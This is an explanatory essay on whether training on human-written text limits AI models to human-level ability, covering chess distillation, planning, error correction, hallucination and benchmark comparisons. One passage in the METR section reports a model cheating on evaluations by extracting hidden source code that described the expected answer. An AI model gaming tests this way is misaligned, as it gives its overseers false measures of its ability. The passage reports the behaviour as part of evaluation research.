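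The steps have to come before the answer. Lin and colleagues considered models that write a hidden string along with the visible text, and proved that the hidden string adds a lot of power if it comes first but none if it comes last. The person who listed the primes did something similar, choosing the factors on scrap paper and publishing only the result. The hidden string doesn't make every problem easy, though. A model can use it to produce a formula together with a solution by choosing the solution first. If someone else supplies the formula, the model still has to search for a solution, and the reasoning may become impossibly long.

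Written steps also make tasks easier to learn. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* describes earlier work showing that models can learn some multi-stage tasks only if the training examples include the reasoning for each stage. Published documents seldom include such reasoning.

A model that reasons in writing before it produces the finished text could spend as much time on a paper as a person does. At 50 tokens a second, spending 277 seconds on each token of the paper would mean writing nearly 14,000 tokens of reasoning for each token published, or about 180 million in total. Whether this would be as useful as 1,000 hours of human work depends on the quality of the reasoning. But the model would not be limited to a single pass, as it is when it writes the finished text straight away.

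### Planning a few words ahead

Even without written reasoning, a transformer keeps intermediate results from earlier tokens and can use them in later passes, so it can spread work over many passes and prepare for a word before reaching it. The chain of steps it can build this way is still limited, because a result from one layer can only feed into higher layers, and only a written token takes the computation back to the first layer.

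The best-known evidence comes from rhyming poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In one test, the model completed a couplet with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features (patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts) for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", were already active at the end of the first line, six tokens before the rhyme. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they suppressed the feature for the rhyme itself, it ended with "jaguar".

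Later studies found less consistent evidence of planning in other models. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave a similar poem to a Gemma model from Google and found no sign of planning. It suggests the model improvised, choosing a rhyme late in the line by combining sounds and themes. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reported evidence of planning. It counted a model as planning only if the model represented the rhyme at the end of the first line and also chose words in the second line that led up to it. But *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that Qwen-3, an open model with 14 billion parameters, did little planning at the start of the second line and activated features for the approaching end of the line only about halfway through.

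Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between information that researchers can read from a model's internal state and information that the model uses. A rhyme could be readable in the state but have no effect on what the model writes. To test for use, the paper replaces the state at one point with the state from a poem with a different rhyme, and checks whether the model then writes to that rhyme.

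Claude 3.5 Haiku had also received post-training, so the experiment doesn't show that text prediction alone taught it to plan. Choosing a rhyme six tokens early also takes far less planning than structuring a research paper. But the experiment does show that a fluent line can depend on a choice the model made several forward passes earlier, so the computation behind a word can include more than the single pass that outputs it.

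### Learning the results of a slow search

A model can also learn to give an answer directly that somebody else needed a long search to find. This is called amortisation, by analogy with spreading the cost of a purchase over many years. The search takes a lot of work, but once a network has learned from its results, each later answer takes little computation.

Chess allows a controlled test, because a chess engine can search as long as researchers want and its strength is easy to measure. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the engine Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million human games on Lichess, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken one processor about 8,864 days. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's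 estimate of the chance of winning after each move. To play, the network evaluates every legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and picks the one with the highest estimate, without looking further ahead.

The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8 per cent for Stockfish. It couldn't have solved them from memory, because only 1.3 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data. It must have learned a fairly general approximation of what the search would find.

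It was still much weaker than Stockfish. In a tournament between programs, the teacher outrated the pupil by 412 points, and the same tournament included two other engines that could play with or without search:

| System | Rating without search | Rating with search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, and its teacher Stockfish | 2299 | 2711 | 412 |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 | 478 |
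| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 | 440 |

For AlphaZero and Leela, the first column is for the network that estimates the chance of winning. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the engines differ in their training and in what they know about the game so far, so the table is only a rough guide. But in each case, search still improved play a lot after a network had learned from enormous amounts of play or analysis.

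Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was only 2299, rather than 2895. When it was winning easily, it sometimes switched between different ways of finishing the game, because it evaluated each position with no memory of its plan. For the games on Lichess, the researchers therefore had Stockfish choose among the network's top moves once all of them looked certain to win. Replacing search with a fixed number of steps also didn't save time, and the network was too slow to compete under the time limits of computer chess.

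In another experiment, Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers, and therefore of serial steps, in a smaller network while keeping the number of parameters the same. The share of puzzles solved rose from 55 per cent with two layers to 81 per cent with 16, then fell slightly with 32.

The type of training data also mattered. A small network that learned to evaluate every legal move solved 83 per cent of the puzzles, while one that learned only to predict Stockfish's chosen move solved 66 per cent. Most of this difference seems to come from the amount of data, because each position gives about 30 evaluations but only one best move. Training on published text is closer to the weaker method, since a document shows the sentence its writers chose but not how they rated the alternatives.

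*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trained another network to play without search, using Stockfish 17's evaluations. The Leela team built networks that are similar in size to those of Ruoss and colleagues but play better with less computation, so network design caused at least some of the gap between the Ruoss networks and Stockfish.

The network didn't outperform its demonstrator, Stockfish with time to search, but without using search itself, it outperformed almost every human. The comparison with humans is the important one for the ceiling argument. If the demonstrator is a research team with a year to work, a model could likewise fall well short of the team and still do better than any member could do alone in an afternoon. Chess shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens with prose. Stockfish supplied 15 billion consistent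 judgements about one game with fixed rules, and no research team has supplied anything similar.

### Distillation on purpose

Developers can run a slow process themselves instead of waiting for people to publish the results of slow work. They record the process's answers and train a fast model to give the same answers directly, which is called distillation. The chess network is an example with one round of training.

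Expert iteration repeats the round. A network suggests promising moves, a search uses them to find better moves than the network would have chosen, and the network trains on what the search found. The improved network makes the next search better. AlphaZero learned chess in roughly this way by playing against itself. The network had something to learn in each round because the search played better than the network did. Even at the end of training, as the table shows, AlphaZero with search was 478 points stronger than its value network alone.

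Christiano's iterated amplification applies the same idea to questions that have no game score. A person splits a hard question into parts, gives each part to a copy of an AI assistant, and combines the results into a better answer than the assistant could have given alone. Developers then train the assistant to produce such answers directly, and the person uses the improved assistant for harder questions. After several rounds, one pass of the model can do work that would originally have taken a large organisation of people and assistants a long time.

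Ordinary training on finished text resembles a single, unplanned round of this. Several people worked slowly to produce the catalyst paper, and the model learns to produce its sentences quickly. But the chemist, the statistician and the editor chose one question, answered it once and didn't write down most of what they did. A developer who runs a slow process on purpose can choose the questions, collect as many answers as the budget allows and check whether the fast model's answers are as good.

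With one round of distillation, the slow process remains a natural limit, and Ruoss and colleagues think training of their kind is unlikely to take a network far beyond its teacher. In later rounds, the teacher includes the improved model, so the limit can rise, but only if the slow process is still better than the fast model it is built from and the fast model keeps enough of the improvement. In chess, mistakes show up quickly because the rules decide who won. But in iterated amplification, a person who combines the parts badly can pass an error to the next model, which then helps produce the training data for the one after that.

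## What finished text leaves out: drafts, corrections and evidence

Ruoss and colleagues' chess network learned the results of Stockfish's searches without learning to search, and it still played fast games at grandmaster level. A research paper is harder to learn from in this way. Its authors collected data, worked out what it meant, wrote bad drafts and caught mistakes, and very little of this appears on the page. A model trained on a million papers could therefore be worse at parts of this work than a person who has written one.

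### Books without the writing of them

Steve Newman made this argument in *Process vs. Product* (2023), a newsletter post on why he thought human-level AI was not close. He wrote that GPT-4's training data probably included the Sherlock Holmes stories but nothing about how Arthur Conan Doyle devised their plots, and that it included working computer programs but not the debugging that made them work.

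His simplest example is long multiplication. Schools teach children a procedure and make them practise it, rather than expecting them to discover the method from a list of correct answers. GPT-4 wasn't trained this way, and it got 3,523 times 5,573 wrong in all ten attempts.

People writing longer works often stop to revise their plan or earlier text before continuing. Someone writing a textbook may realize in the middle of a chapter that the idea they are about to explain depends on one that comes later. They move that idea earlier in the outline, adjust an example in a previous chapter and then carry on. A model can learn the corrected order from the finished book, but the book contains no example of somebody noticing that the original order was wrong.

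Some records of the process do exist. Newman describes a tool that Google trained on the sequence of edits its programmers made, rather than on finished code. Starting from an empty file, it first wrote a working skeleton of a program, then added functions one at a time, changing earlier lines when a new function required it. But the training data contained only the edits, not the programmers' thinking between them or the times they ran the program to see what it did. Such records are also scarce. Newman remarked that a trillion recorded steps of novel-writing would be hard to find, and the writing logs that Le and colleagues collected contain 61,504 actions.

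Newman concluded from this that language models were "a side track on the path to human-level general intelligence". He listed three developments that could prove him wrong. Computers might learn to learn from small amounts of data, as people do. Language models might become good enough to work through a complex task by writing out each step, perhaps with suitable training examples. Or a model might train on so many finished works that it could produce a new textbook in one go by matching patterns. He was fairly sceptical of the second and thought the third unlikely.

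The second has largely happened. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which write out their working before they answer and can try an approach, check it and try another. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured the difference with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of words with a number for each, then is given some of the words and has to add up their numbers. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions when it had to answer straight away. R1, the version that reasons first, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100.

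The result counts against Newman's forecast but not against his diagnosis, because developers achieved it by rewarding models for correct answers, not by adding more finished text. He had described the same method in AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. He doubted that it would extend easily to tasks such as writing novels, where nobody can score the result automatically. Addition can be scored automatically, so the experiment doesn't test that doubt.

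### How one mistake leads to another

Published text also contains few corrections. As Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models*, people who notice a mistake while writing an article delete it. So a model that makes a mistake has to continue from a kind of text that is rare in its training data.

A forum commenter gave the example of a model writing chess commentary. The model writes that White has captured the queen when the queen is still on the board. Chess books in the training data almost never make this mistake, so the model continues as if the queen were gone. Some of the moves it then suggests are illegal, and the text looks less like a chess book with every sentence.

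Researchers on imitation learning worked out how bad this can get before language models became popular. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a bound that two of them had proved earlier. Let *T* be the number of steps, and let *ε* be the learner's average chance of a mistake in situations that the demonstrator would have got into. The chance of making a mistake at some point is at most *Tε*. In the worst case, that mistake ruins every step after it, and there are at most *T* of these. The expected number of ruined steps is therefore at most

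*T* × *Tε* = *T*²*ε*

For a text of 1,000 tokens and one mistake per 10,000 tokens, the bound is 100 wrong tokens, although a model that always recovered at once would make only a tenth of a mistake on average. Some tasks come close to the worst case. If the text should alternate between two symbols, for example, one mistake can put the model out of step until a second mistake puts it back. The formula that Ross and colleagues quote for an example of this kind gives about 47 wrong tokens.

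The bound is much lower if the learner can recover from its mistakes. If it always recovers within *u* steps, the bound is *uTε*, which grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. With *u* = 5, the 1,000-token text has at most half a ruined token on average. But here *ε* is the chance of a mistake in the situations that the learner itself gets into, so the learner needs training in those situations.

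Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, a method for providing it. The learner first trains on recordings of the demonstrator. It then acts alone, and the demonstrator labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The learner trains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. In a racing game, for example, when the learner drifts towards the edge of the track, a human driver shows how to steer back, which recordings of good driving would seldom include. Like Cohen and Hutter's theorem, DAgger needs a demonstrator who can answer questions, which finished text doesn't provide.

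### Why the bound may be too pessimistic

The *T*² bound treats *ε* as fixed. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that with the logarithmic loss, which language models use, longer demonstrations can also make *ε* smaller. A policy that rarely goes wrong at each step, but often does over a whole document, gives real documents less probability than a policy that never goes wrong, so its loss is noticeably higher.

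Their result for a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation is that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the learner's expected score is lower than the demonstrator's by at most

8*R* × log(2|Π|/*δ*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and *R* is the highest possible total score. The length *T* does not appear. If an examiner gives the whole text a single mark between 0 and 1, *R* is 1 and a longer text is no harder to imitate well. If every step can earn a point, *R* equals *T*, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length rather than to its square.

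This depends on the learner using the same parameters at every step, as standard language models do. It also requires a consistent demonstrator, but the same author might continue a sentence differently on another day. Foster and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator varies and every step is marked, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with *T*², though length still makes no difference if the whole text gets a single mark. They also trained imitators to control a simulated walking robot and play an Atari game, and the imitators did about as well on long runs as on short ones. In a simplified test with language models, length again had little effect, though they call those results more nuanced.

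The hardest condition for finished text to meet is that the learner's list of policies must include the demonstrator's. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when the demonstrator's policy is missing from the list, so that the learner can at best approximate its source. They prove that with next-token prediction, the gap between the learner and the best model available to it can widen as the text gets longer. A more robust version of the training limits the widening, but every objective of this type still lets the gap grow at least in proportion to the length. Other types of method could in principle avoid this growth.

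This second result probably applies to research papers, since a network can at best approximate a process that included months of laboratory work.

### Do models imitate their own mistakes?

Commenters discussing the chess example disagreed about whether the problem is real. One objected that models cope well with users' prompts, which usually differ more from the training data than anything the model writes does. Another suggested testing for the problem by having a model play several games in a row and checking whether it gets worse.

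Sinha and colleagues ran a better-controlled version of that test with their adding task. They gave open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters one word per turn and asked for the running total without written working. All but the smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best was more likely than not to have made a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5.

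To find the cause of the decline, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. When they made every answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the text alone causes some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, and larger models were no less affected.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that this follows from training on likely continuations. Their explanation fits the rule for predicting a text with hidden facts *z* behind it. A page with several wrong sums probably comes from somebody who is bad at sums, so the best prediction is that the next sum is wrong too. A careful author who finds an error becomes more careful, but a model that predicts text may become more likely to make another. This is correct behaviour for a pure imitator, because the training data would lead one to expect more errors.

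The thinking models in the study were largely immune to their earlier mistakes. Small improvements in accuracy can also make up for a lot of missing corrections, even if a model never recovers from a mistake. For such a model, raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent per step raises the number of steps it can complete half the time from 69 to 693.

### Training on mistakes and their repair

If published text lacks corrections, developers can write some and add them. Ye and colleagues tested this with small models and computer-generated word problems, so they knew exactly where every mistake was. A typical problem describes how many backpacks of various kinds are in the rooms of several schools, each number in terms of others, and the model has to find one of the totals. The solution works out one quantity per sentence. The numbers are kept small to make the arithmetic easy, so the difficulty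 is in choosing the right order. The usual mistake is to start defining a quantity before working out the ones it depends on.

A model trained only on correct solutions with up to 15 operations got 78 per cent right on one of the hardest test sets, where the problems took 23 operations.

Right after the model had named a quantity too early, a simple classifier that read the network's internal state could detect the mistake about 60 per cent of the time, even though the training data contained no wrong solutions. Ye and colleagues think that the model's attention is spread over many candidate quantities until it names one, and only then concentrates on computing that one, for which the inputs are missing. By then the words are part of the text, and the training data contains no examples of how to take them back.

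The researchers first used a classifier to detect the model's mistakes. When it found one, software deleted the sentence and the model tried again. This raised accuracy only from 78 to 80 per cent.

Then they changed the training data. At the start of each sentence, the program would sometimes insert a quantity that could not yet be worked out, then a marker meaning "go back", then the correct sentence. When the program did this half the time, accuracy on the same test rose to 94 per cent. The model trained on the same number of tokens as before, so it saw fewer problems.

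A model can train on text full of mistakes and still make few of them. When the program inserted mistakes 20 per cent of the time, the model went back less than 0.3 times per problem. Four in five sentences in the training text still started correctly, and the mistakes were scattered over many different quantities, so a correct start was still the most likely one. At a low temperature, the model picks the most likely start, much as a vote among weak chess players removes their separate blunders. The examples of going back matter only on the rare occasions when the model makes a mistake.

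The timing of the corrections also mattered. Adding them after the main training, with a popular method that adjusts only a small share of a model's parameters, never worked as well as including them from the start and sometimes made the model worse. Retraining all the parameters did work, but took as much compute as starting with the corrections. Ye and colleagues conclude that models learn to detect errors from correct text with almost no extra training, but must learn separately to correct them. They did not test reinforcement learning, which has since produced models that correct themselves.

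Their problems are much tidier than prose, and they don't claim that this data would help in building real models. But they found that the mistakes needn't be realistic. Copying a later step of the solution in front of the current one and marking it as an error worked nearly as well, and anyone could do this to any worked solution in mathematics. It is less clear how to do it to an essay on the causes of a war, which has no fixed list of steps and no agreed way of telling a mistake from an opinion.

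Editing therefore affects a model's limits in two opposite ways. When a colleague corrects six mistakes in a draft, a model that faithfully imitates the result becomes more accurate, but its training text loses six potential examples of someone making a mistake and fixing it. A forum thread in which a student posts a faulty proof, reads an objection and tries again is a worse source of proofs than a textbook, but it may be a better source on how to repair a proof.

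### Putting the thought back

Finished text also leaves out most of the thinking that connects one sentence to the next. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, describe web text as the compressed result of a much longer thought process. To learn from a research paper, readers work out why its writers made a claim and connect it with what they already know. Ruan and colleagues asked whether a model would learn more if somebody did this work for it.

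They took 480 million tokens of web pages about mathematics and divided them into passages of about eight sentences. GPT-4o mini read each passage with the text before it and wrote the thoughts that might have led from the earlier text to the passage, including missing background knowledge and reasoning steps. The thoughts came to 1.1 billion tokens, more than twice the length of the pages.

The researchers then gave a small existing 1.1-billion-parameter model a further 8 billion tokens of training on this material. They trained copies of it for the same length of time on other versions of the data. The scores are percentages of correct answers on competition problems (MATH), school word problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics (MMLU-STEM).

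| Training text | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 480 million tokens, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 | 27.3 |
| 8 billion tokens of web pages, without repetition | 11.2 | 13.3 | 30.6 |
| Pages rephrased by GPT-4o mini | 11.1 | 12.4 | 31.4 |
| Pages rephrased with reasoning added | 19.4 | 21.1 | 34.5 |
| Original pages with thoughts before each passage | 25.4 | 33.6 | 35.9 |

Ruan and colleagues expected the model in the second row to be the upper limit, since it uses about 17 times as much real text, but the model with the reconstructed thoughts easily outperformed it.

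Some of that gain came from the mathematical knowledge of GPT-4o mini, the much stronger model that wrote the thoughts. The fourth row partly controls for this, because GPT-4o mini also wrote the reasoning there. Thoughts tied to the passages they explain still did better than reasoning worked into a rewritten page. When the researchers mixed the thoughts with unrelated passages, the MATH score fell to 22.4.

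They also had the small model write its own thoughts, after first training it on 240 million tokens with thoughts by GPT-4o mini. It wrote four candidates for each passage. The method then chose among them at random, favoring thoughts that were plausible in themselves and made the passage easier to predict. A new copy of the model trained on the chosen thoughts and wrote better ones, and the process repeated. Scores on MATH improved for three rounds. This resembles expert iteration in chess, but each round is checked by how well the thoughts predict what a human wrote instead of by who won the game.

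These thoughts are reconstructions, and probably differ from what the authors were thinking. The model that writes them already has the passage they must lead to, so they lead straight to it. A real author may have spent a week on an approach that failed, but the reconstruction is unlikely to include it. Ye and colleagues added false starts but had to invent them. Ruan and colleagues added only the reasoning, without false starts.

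Both experiments trained models by ordinary next-token prediction, so they suggest that much of the shortfall comes from what published text omits rather than from imitation itself. A model that imitated people who showed their work would have fewer of these gaps.

### Inventing the evidence

Reconstructed thoughts can explain why researchers chose to survey 412 patients, but they can't supply the patients' answers. An author who writes "We surveyed 412 patients" has normally done the survey first, so the sentence is good evidence that the survey took place, but it stops being evidence when a model generates it.

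Ortega and colleagues, whose player opens a box at random and becomes certain that it contains the prize, apply the same analysis to language models. Let *z* again stand for the hidden facts behind a text, and let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be its first three parts. If a person wrote all of them, the probability of *z* is proportional to

*p*(*z*) × *p*(*x*₁|*z*) × *p*(*x*₂|*z*, *x*₁) × *p*(*x*₃|*z*, *x*₁, *x*₂)

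If the person wrote *x*₁ and *x*₃ but the model generated *x*₂, the third factor should be dropped, because it measures how well *z* explains a decision to write *x*₂, and nobody who knew *z* made that decision. In statistical terms, keeping the factor means conditioning on *x*₂ as an observation, while dropping it treats *x*₂ as an intervention by the model.

Suppose a user types the opening of a paper about pain after surgery, and half of all papers that open this way report a survey. A sentence like "We surveyed 412 patients" comes next in 10 per cent of the papers with a survey and in 0.1 per cent of the others. Someone who reads that sentence in a published paper should raise the probability of a survey from 50 to 99 per cent. If the model has just generated the sentence itself, the probability should stay at 50 per cent. Ordinary text prediction treats the two cases alike, so the model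 goes on to give a response rate, the patients' average age and a table of their answers, as a paper with a survey would.

A model could do all of this while predicting text extremely well. A better imitator would make fewer mistakes in chess commentary, and Ortega and colleagues note that DAgger helps less as a learner gets closer to predicting its demonstrator exactly. But the confusion between conditioning and intervention remains however powerful the network is and however much data it has. For example, a perfect imitator of medical papers would still write realistic reports of surveys that nobody carried out.

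A simulation with five slot machines shows how persistent the confusion can be. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The model is given all of these numbers, but not which machine is best, and has to imitate the expert for 20 rounds.

If the model plays machine 3 and loses, the odds that machine 3 is the best one, compared with any other machine, should fall to a third of what they were. But the model treats its own choice as if an expert had made it, and an expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. The model therefore multiplies the odds by six and divides them by three, so they double after a loss. In two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues print, the model settled on a machine that wasn't the best. When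 they treated its choices as interventions, it was playing mostly the best machine by the end of all three runs.

Ortega and colleagues again propose training with an expert who knows the hidden facts, watches what the learner does, and shows the right action in each situation the learner reaches. They call the problem open when only recordings are available. Even a collection of every possible document wouldn't solve it, because the text doesn't record which facts were behind each sentence. A developer would have to add assumptions about those facts.

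The problem disappears if the text so far already reveals the relevant facts. If the user pastes in the survey data, the model can take "412" from the data, and conditioning and intervention lead to the same prediction. For text prediction to be a sound way to do an author's job, everything relevant that the author knew has to be in the input or follow from it. Deriving a theorem from stated axioms meets this condition, but reporting an experiment meets it only if the results are in the prompt.

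### Facts that nothing in the text determines

A language model hallucinates when it states something false or made up as if it were true. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Kalai and Vempala that a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often it is right, must hallucinate at some minimum rate on certain kinds of facts.

A model can assign good probabilities and still write false statements. Suppose it has to give the number of patients in a small study that it has no information about. Its probabilities reflect how common each number is in such studies, and none is above 1 per cent. If those probabilities are right, any number it writes has at least a 99 per cent chance of being wrong. A lower temperature wouldn't help, because even the most likely number is almost certainly wrong.

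Instead of inventing a number, a model could leave it out or admit not knowing it, but finished papers contain few examples of either. Authors who can't remember a figure leave a gap in the draft, then look the figure up and fill it in before anyone else reads the paper. If they can't find it, they cut the sentence. Published papers therefore give a model many definite figures to learn from and hardly any gaps. Conversations and forum threads contain more admissions of ignorance, and developers can add others in post-training. But *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that post-training and the way people use a model afterwards can also cause hallucinations, so missing evidence is only one source of invented facts.

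Giving a model tools deals with the missing evidence more directly. If the model searches a medical database and the software returns 31 studies, that number comes from outside the model, which is right to treat it as an observation. A model that never ran the search could write the same report word for word, but it would still have no evidence for the number.

Ortega and colleagues warn that training a later model on generated text will only confirm the delusions of the model that wrote it. Reports of real and invented surveys both reach the later model as tokens, so it can't tell them apart. If the corpus contained enough invented surveys, "We surveyed 412 patients" would no longer be good evidence of a survey, even when a person wrote it.

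## How models compare with individuals and with teams

A model can gain from combining the work of many writers and learning the results of slow work, but it can also lose from training without the drafts, corrections and evidence behind the text. Theory doesn't settle which effect is larger, but researchers can give models and people the same task and compare the results. The outcome depends heavily on which people they choose and how long those people get.

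Nearly all the systems in these tests have had post-training, and many also reason in writing, run programs or search the web. When one of them beats a person, imitation may have supplied most of the ability or only the starting point. A win is therefore evidence against a human ceiling on these systems, but not necessarily against a ceiling on imitation alone. A loss is slightly more informative about imitation, because if imitation isn't enough with this help, it probably isn't enough alone. That inference can still fail, since post-training can make a model worse at some things, possibly including fiction.

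### One person working against the clock

The ceiling argument is usually about one person at a keyboard. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has run the closest thing to a test against such a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained computer tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents (models that can run commands and act over many steps). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of most tasks as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeeded, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task.

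METR then fits a curve that gives a model's chance of success at each task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026) lists some of the estimates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT; 4 minutes for GPT-4; 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1; 3 hours for GPT-5; and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

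A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. It doesn't show that the model is as good as a person who has 12 hours, because METR averages only the successful human attempts and so leaves out how often people fail at the same tasks. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

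The estimates for recent models are very uncertain because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge them. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took a person eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, and the confidence interval for its horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. The analysis also affects the estimates more for recent models. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a single modelling mistake had lowered their horizons by up to 20 per cent.

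Some models also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated its cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Finding the answer this way doesn't show that it could have solved the task without cheating.

METR published new measurements in a November 2026 post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In a news article, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports some of the results, partly by way of another news outlet. He reports that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. No model met METR's standard on open-ended work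 that requires judgment. Faisal describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates, so the comparison may depend less on people who actually did the work.

Even good measurements of these tasks would apply only to some kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) noted that horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. He also calls many of the tasks unrealistic and quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work, which includes being scored automatically and having no one to work with.

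For the ceiling argument, that last difference is partly an advantage, because a person with no colleagues, editor or earlier knowledge of the project is close to the individual the argument is about. But few professionals work like this, and METR compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows models managing much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark suggests.

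The rise in time horizons also can't be attributed to imitation. o1's horizon was ten times GPT-4's, but o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, and developers had changed much else in the 21 months between the two releases.

### Trained writers imitating novelists

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, came closer to testing the imitation of edited text. They asked 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each author, the writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the new passage. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit.

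GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro first worked from the same instructions. For 30 of the authors, the researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works, except for the passages the outlines were based on. The 28 writers and 516 other college-educated readers compared human and AI passages in pairs, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

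The table gives the chance that a reader chose the AI passage. The figures for models without fine-tuning are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| Readers | Judged on | AI without fine-tuning | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | Closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA writers | Quality of writing | 27% | 58% |
| Other readers | Closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
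| Other readers | Quality of writing | 57% | 70% |

After fine-tuning, even the trained writers preferred the model's prose to their peers'. Those peers were also imitating the novelists, so the result suggests that the model can imitate Rushdie better than a talented young writer can, not that it writes better than Rushdie. The prose it imitated was sometimes the work of both an author and a translator, because the researchers used translations for authors who don't write in English, such as Han Kang.

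The writers each worked alone, while published novels have usually been edited. Training on edited novels could have given the model an advantage, but the writers also had edited passages to imitate. Testing whether editing made a difference would also require training a model on the same authors' unedited drafts.

The result is harder to interpret because GPT-4o had already been through post-training. Fine-tuning it on novels is imitation, and models without that step lost badly when trained writers judged them, so imitation clearly helped. But it may have helped partly by undoing an effect of post-training. An AI-text detector flagged 97 per cent of the passages from models without fine-tuning and 3 per cent of those from the fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that clichés accounted for part of the trained writers' dislike of the detectable passages. If those clichés came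 from post-training, the fine-tuning may have restored an ability that the base model already had.

The amount of text by each author made little difference either. If the model had been gradually acquiring a novelist's skill, it would probably have done better with authors who had written more. This suggests that the model could already write well and needed only enough examples to settle on a style.

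The experiment mainly tested prose. The outline supplied the events, so the model didn't have to devise a plot, which is the part of Conan Doyle's work that Newman said the finished stories lacked. The experiment also barely tested factual accuracy, because fiction has few facts for a reader to check.

### One expert with hours or days

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from people in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks call for products such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files, and take an expert seven hours on average, though a few take weeks. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the human's work with a model's. The samples were unlabeled, although Grok's sometimes included its name. Each comparison took over an hour.

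In 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or outperformed the human in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI reports 84.9 per cent for its later model GPT-5.5 and 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures include ties, so GPT-5.5's score means that the human did better in 15.1 per cent of comparisons and the model tied or did better in the rest.

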